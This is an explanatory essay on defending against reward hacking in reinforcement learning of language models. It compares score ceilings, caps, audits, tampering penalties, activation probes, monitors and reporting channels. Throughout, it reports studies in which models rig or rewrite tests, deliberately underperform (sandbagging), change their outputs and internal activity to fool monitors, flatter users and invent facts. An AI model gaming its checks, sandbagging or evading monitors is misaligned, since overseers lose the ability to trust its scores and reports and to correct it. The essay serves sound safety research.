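Some models might instead use an ability to reason about consequences to resist training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models deliberately taught to underperform could keep underperforming despite further reinforcement learning.

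Prompted sandbagging and training with a ceiling could also interact. GRPO reinforces every token in a successful attempt, including the written reasoning. Suppose four attempts at the coding task all rig the checks, under a cliff at 0.8. Three score 1.0 and earn −1. In the fourth, the policy writes that a perfect score would look suspicious, fails two checks on purpose and earns 0.8. That attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, so GRPO makes both the lower score and the reasoning behind it more likely. Claude Mythos Preview produced similar reasoning even when the scoring gave it no reason to prefer a lower result. With a capable model, an over-ceiling penalty might therefore only need to strengthen a strategy that the model already considers, so the model wouldn't have to find one by chance.

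## Which designs reduce the risk, and how do ceilings compare with other defences?

A penalty for scoring above the ceiling can reward a model for holding back, because a cheating model can avoid the penalty by failing some checks, because honest work can exceed the ceiling by luck, or because the ceiling is too low. Designers can remove some of these incentives by changing how the ceiling works, but most of those changes let more cheating through. They can also look for the cheating itself, or give the model a better option than cheating.

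### Changing the ceiling

The simplest change is to replace the penalty with a flat cap. That removes the incentive to fail checks on purpose, but it also removes most of the deterrent against cheating. However, hacks that score 1.0 still stay visible to other defences.

Judging the average of many attempts helps with luck. In the earlier example with random answer keys, perfect work averaged 0.8 but went over that ceiling in 37.6% of attempts. Each attempt had ten questions, so 64 attempts have 640, and the standard deviation of their average score is

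√(0.8 × 0.2 / 640) ≈ 0.016

Perfect work would therefore push the average above 0.85 less than once in a thousand times. (With the limit at exactly 0.8, it would still go over about half the time.)

A policy can cheat often and still keep its average reward under a ceiling, though. If its honest attempts average 0.6 and its hacks score 1.0, it can cheat in 62.5% of its attempts before the average passes 0.85. In GRPO, subtracting the same amount from every reward in a group also lowers the group mean by that amount, so no advantage changes. The penalty has to be larger for some attempts than others, but designers can't tell from the average which attempts were hacks. Penalising only the highest scores would bring back some of the incentive to fail checks.

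Another option is to leave a margin above the ceiling. Designers could pay 0.8 for scores of 0.8 and 0.9, and reduce the reward only for a perfect score. If a perfect score earns *v*, perfect work on the ten random questions earns an average of

0.752 − 0.107 × (0.8 − *v*)

Failing one question on purpose earns 0.707, so holding back is better only if *v* is below about 0.38. A reward of 0.5 for a perfect score would give an honest policy no reason to hold back, and would still deter a full hack by any policy that can honestly average more than 0.5. However, a policy that has read the answer key can stop at nine correct answers and earn the full 0.8.

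A margin, like the 10% that Hari and colleagues allowed for measurement noise, also covers small errors in the ceiling. It doesn't help when honest work far exceeds the ceiling, as a kernel might by skipping unnecessary arithmetic.

Designers can penalise a policy only for passing checks that honest work can't pass, without using the total score. This catches most cheats that fail two checks at random, and it doesn't penalise an honest policy for passing other checks by luck.

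This rule may also make a general aversion to high scores less likely. Under a ceiling on the total, "don't pass more than eight checks" and "don't rig the checks" fit the rewards equally well. With penalties on particular checks, a total of 0.8 can earn either 0.8 or −1, depending on which checks the program passed, so the total doesn't reliably predict the reward. But designers have to know which checks are impossible, and if they wrongly mark one as impossible, they punish correct work. The method doesn't work for hardware limits or learned scores, which have no separate checks to penalize.

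### Reviewing high scores instead of penalising them

Designers can also keep a suspicious score out of training until somebody has examined it. NVIDIA's kernel benchmark similarly treats impossible speeds as a reason for an audit. In GRPO, the simplest version is to drop the suspicious attempt from its group. If three honest attempts score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and a hack scores 1.0, dropping the hack leaves the honest attempts with advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, unaffected by the hack.

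Dropping attempts that score above the ceiling weakens the incentive to hold back but doesn't remove it. Suppose a ceiling of 0.8 is too low, and four honest attempts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The two best are dropped, so the attempt at 0.8 gets an advantage of +1 and the one at 0.7 gets −1. Training then reinforces stopping at 0.8 and never reinforces the better programs, although it doesn't push against them as a penalty would. To fix this, somebody has to read the dropped attempts, raise the ceiling and return the honest ones to training.

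Reviewing the attempts that score above the ceiling could take a lot of reading. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained a small model for 400 steps with 256 attempts in each, or 102,400 attempts in all. A rule that wrongly flagged 5% of them would give reviewers about 5,000 honest attempts to read from one modest training run. Reviewers would also miss every hack that scored at or below the ceiling, unless they read a random sample of attempts with ordinary scores too.

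### Testing ability separately

None of these changes would show whether a policy had already learned to hold back. To find out, designers need a test with no ceiling and no opportunity to cheat.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used such a test on small language models that could rewrite the code that checked their programs during training. They measured cheating with that access switched on and programming ability with it switched off. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, cheated on 99.9% of problems when it had access. Without access, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy that had never had access in training. The gap was smaller on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, where Phi-4-mini solved 57.3% and the copy solved 68.2%.

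The test shows a loss of performance that the training reward concealed, but not its cause. Phi-4-mini may have become worse at programming, or it may have kept submitting cheats that no longer worked. A low score after training with a ceiling would be just as ambiguous. Separate tests also don't prevent underperformance, although designers who find it can add tasks with no reward ceiling to the training, so that full effort earns more reward.

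### Penalising tampering

A ceiling infers cheating from the score. When designers can detect the cheating directly, they can penalise that instead.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where cheating is easy to detect. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, as in the game Countdown. It receives one file for its solution and another that tests the solution, and it can edit both. Instead of writing a valid sum, it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. Both cheats alter something the model was supposed to leave alone, so a program can catch them by comparing the files before and after.

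Khalifa and colleagues gave an honest solution a reward of 1, a detected hack 1 − *p*, and a failure 0, and tried penalties *p* of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a detected hack earned 0.25, more than a failure. A policy that can honestly solve a share *q* of the problems earns *q* on average by doing so, and would earn a higher reward by always hacking if *q* is below 1 − *p*.

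They tested the penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model first trained on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. Without a defence, reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate to 96%. All three penalties kept the rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model's rate of honest solutions recovered and kept improving.

Instructions not to cheat suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but they also made the model worse at solving problems honestly. Under the stricter of two wordings, it stopped solving any problems. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. This method requires a reliable check of every example, but only once.

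The penalties also reduced cheating on other benchmarks. On HumanEval, the share of cheats among programs that passed the visible tests fell from 0.38 to 0.15. On LeetCodeDataset, which has harder problems, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. Another language model identified the cheating, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with people's. Even with the penalties, the rate on HumanEval was five times the 0.03 that Khalifa and colleagues measured before any of this training.

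A ceiling would have had no effect in this environment, because honest solutions and hacks both pass the test and earn the same score. The tampering penalty gives an honest policy no incentive to underperform, since solving more problems always earns more. Even a detected hack earns more than a failure, so the policy never gains by failing on purpose. However, a policy that can't solve a problem still earns more by cheating than by failing.

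The penalty also misses cheating that doesn't change the protected files. On HumanEval, the models cheated by copying answers from the visible tests into their own programs, which comparing the test files wouldn't reveal.

### Penalising an internal sign of cheating

Wu and Tang's defence uses the model's internal activity instead of its files. They wrote pairs of sentences that were similar in length and structure but differed in attitude. One pair contrasted a worker who closes support tickets without fixing anything with one who fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut" direction. During training, they measured how strongly the model's activity on each attempt pointed in that direction.

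They expressed this measurement as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, and reduced the reward only when *z* was positive. In the more successful of two versions,

modified reward = reward × (1 − 2 / (1 + e^−*z*)) if *z* > 0

The usual reward for passing all the tests was 3.5. An attempt barely above the group's average gets almost nothing, and an attempt one standard deviation above it gets about −1.6.

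The one-sided rule penalises attempts whose signal is above the average and leaves the reward unchanged for those below it. If attempts below the average received a bonus, the policy could raise its reward by suppressing the signal further, without cheating any less. Withholding that bonus is similar to using a flat cap, which removes the extra reward for scores above the ceiling. The policy still has some incentive to suppress the signal, because a hack whose signal falls below the average escapes the penalty.

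The table shows results for models trained with the loophole open. Each honest score is the share of LeetCode programming problems that the model solved with the loophole closed.

| Model | Cheating rate, no defence | Cheating rate, with penalty | Honest score, no defence | Honest score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
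| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

The penalty didn't fully restore Phi-4-mini's score, which was 15.2% when the model trained without the loophole or the penalty. But the penalty did little harm when Wu and Tang applied it to training without the loophole, where the model still scored 15.0%. This is surprising, because the formula takes the reward from above-average attempts even in a group where no attempt uses a loophole.

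The method works without correct answers or examples of cheating, but it needs access to the model's internal activity and a signal that continues to track cheating. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly moved during training without the penalty. This doesn't show that the direction would stay reliable once the policy benefits from avoiding it.

In another experiment, they limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each training step, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. This made honest work less rewarding, and the lower the limit, the sooner the models started cheating. A reward ceiling limits scores rather than the number of successes, but one that penalises good honest work by mistake might also encourage the cheating it was meant to prevent.

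### Monitors that a policy can fool

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested penalties from two kinds of monitor, a language model that read the answers and a probe (a small network that reads the policy's internal activity). They used the loophole from their earlier LessWrong experiments, in which Qwen 3 4B could replace the function that ran its tests.

In that first round, with three runs per set-up, a perfectly accurate monitor almost eliminated cheating. The rate was about 0% when the monitor penalised hacks and 0.9% when it dropped them from training. Dropping worked slightly less well because it didn't stop the model from replacing the test function in programs that were correct anyway, which the model did more often as training continued. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged attempts and in one that penalised them. Penalising did slightly more damage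 to honest programming than dropping did.

The later paper used ten runs per set-up and trained for twice as long, and its results were less encouraging. Under a standard penalty from either kind of monitor, most runs still learned to cheat. The model changed its answers, and in the probe runs also its internal activity, in ways that made cheating harder to detect. Simulated monitors with random errors worked better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

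How accurate a monitor has to be depends partly on the rewards. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flagged program lost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average. Honest work earns about 1.25, given that the model could solve about 35% of the problems when cheating typically took off. By the same arithmetic, hacking earns more than honest work when the monitor is right less than 82.5% of the time. A monitor that starts above that level can fall below it as the policy adapts.

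Larger penalties suppressed cheating better but sometimes also stopped the model from solving tasks honestly. In the harshest version, the penalty was proportional to the probe's reading, *r*, which ranges from 0 to 1, and could reach 6, twice the reward for correctness. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only wrong answers. A correct program earns 3.5 − 6*r*, while a wrong one with a reading of zero earns 0.5, so the wrong program earns more whenever the correct one has a reading above 0.5.

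Of these results, this comes closest to a penalty that teaches underperformance. It supports the worry that a policy will give up good work if the penalty for looking suspicious is large enough. But the penalty depended on the probe's reading rather than a high score, and a model that gives only wrong answers may have lost the ability to do better. Wong and colleagues count these runs as hacking the monitor.

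Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run learned to cheat on the standard set, compared with 60% on an easier set. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that models turn to cheating when honest work earns too little reward.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with improved monitors that flagged more attempts. One test involved medical advice, where the model earned 1 for agreeing with a physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. A ceiling couldn't discourage this flattery, because the flattery earned less than the honest maximum. The improved language-model monitor reduced it by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. The improved probe did almost as well, with a 1.2-point loss of performance. But in a biography-writing task, where the model cheated by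 inventing facts, the improved probe reduced cheating by only 9 points, while the language-model monitor reduced it by 86.2.

A ceiling can be useful even when designers can detect cheating directly, because a monitor and a ceiling can miss different hacks. A policy can get past a monitor with a convincing explanation but still get an impossible score. The monitor can also catch hacks that produce plausible scores. A flat cap is the safer kind of ceiling to combine with a monitor, because it limits the reward for undetected hacks without adding an incentive to score low.

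### Letting the model report a faulty test

In the coding task, an honest policy cannot gain from noticing that two checks are wrong. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested what happens when models can report such faults. Eight models from five companies attempted nine programming problems with defective checkers. Each model worked under four conditions: with a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, with a written policy against hacking, with both, and with neither.

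The models cheated in 23.6% of attempts with neither the tool nor the policy, 15.0% with the tool alone, 9.7% with the policy alone and 5.3% with both. The share of problems they solved hardly changed, from 50.6% with neither to 52.5% with both. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault.

The tool apparently let models act on problems they had already detected. Across the study, their reasoning or code comments contained concerns about a test in 44.3% of attempts, but their submitted answers mentioned those concerns in only 11.8%.

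Models could use reporting as an excuse to give up. Gomez checked this with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which reported faults most often. It solved about as many problems as before, and its attempts with a report lasted longer than those without one. The prompt also told models that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the instruction may have mattered more than the tool. Gomez acknowledges that the experiment can't separate their effects. With both the tool and the policy, the two Gemini models continued to cheat, while the other six models stopped entirely.

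None of this involved training. Zhong and colleagues had similarly found that letting models report an impossible task and quit greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

In the coding task, designers could give a tenth of the score for correctly reporting each contradictory check and nothing for passing it. Honest work could then earn 1.0, while rigging all ten checks would earn 0.8. But a policy that rigged the eight legitimate checks and reported the other two would still earn 1.0.

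Rewarding reports could also give the policy a new way to underperform. If a report earned full marks for the whole task, the policy might report every difficult task as broken. Giving credit only for the faulty check, and only after somebody has verified the fault, would largely remove that incentive. The high accuracy in Gomez's study doesn't show how models would behave if they were rewarded for reporting, because the models in that study earned nothing for it.

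### Giving reward-seeking a harmless outlet

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that some cheating will earn reward whatever designers do. Training could then also reinforce worse motives, such as a desire for power. The paper proposes first giving the model a relatively harmless motive, a wish to score well on the current task, so that training strengthens that one instead. The name comes from the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam.

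Developers would teach the model to want a high score before reinforcement learning, for example through training documents that compare scores to school grades. When the model was in use, they would tell it that it would receive the maximum score whatever it did. A model that believed this would have no reason to cheat for a higher score, and could act on its other motives. Developers would not need to know the highest score that could be earned legitimately, but the model would have to trust what they told it about its score.

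Redwood Research lists several objections. The model might cheat earlier and more often in training because its designers have made scoring well so prominent. It might lose its better motives. It might also learn cheats as reflexes, which a promised score wouldn't stop. According to the proposal, reflexes are easier to notice and train away, and the other drawbacks may be worth accepting if the alternative is a model with more dangerous aims. The idea is intended as a backup for when other methods fail, and the proposal includes no experimental results.

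The proposal could also cause underperformance. A model that had learned to work hard for a high score might stop trying once it was guaranteed the maximum. Promising extra score for good work could restore the effort, but it could also restore the reason to cheat. Wanting a high score would also be a problem under an over-ceiling penalty. A model that knew scores above 0.8 lost reward would have a direct reason to aim for exactly 0.8.

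### The defences side by side

| Defence | Information needed | Hacks missed | Incentive to underperform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-ceiling penalty | The legitimate maximum | Hacks at or below the ceiling | Strong if honest work can exceed the ceiling; cheats also gain by failing checks |
| Flat cap | The legitimate maximum | Hacks at or below the cap; those above it lose only the excess reward | None from the score itself |
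| Limit on the average score | The highest honest average | Many, if the policy's other attempts score low | Small for honest work if there is a margin; cheats can offset hacks with poor attempts |
| Penalty with a margin | The legitimate maximum and the likely size of errors | Hacks within the margin or below it | Small if the margin covers luck and errors |
| Penalty on impossible checks | Which checks honest work can't pass | Hacks that avoid those checks | None for honest work if the list is correct |
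| Review of high scores | The legitimate maximum, and reviewers' time | Hacks at or below the ceiling | Weak, if reviewers return honest attempts to training |
| Penalty for tampering | Which files or values should stay unchanged | Cheating that leaves them alone | None for honest work |
| Penalty on an internal signal | The model's internal activity, and a signal that tracks cheating | Hacks with a below-average signal | Possible if good work raises the signal |
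| Penalty from a monitor | A sufficiently accurate monitor | Hacks that fool the monitor | Possible with large penalties |
| Dropping flagged attempts | A sufficiently accurate monitor | Hacks that fool the monitor, and related habits | Weak, if the monitor often flags good work |
| Reporting channel | Someone to verify the reports | Cheating by models that don't use it | No sign in Gomez's tests; possible if training rewards false reports |
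| Harmless outlet | No task information, but a model that trusts promises about its score | Cheating during training, and reflexive cheating afterwards | Possible once the model has a guaranteed maximum |
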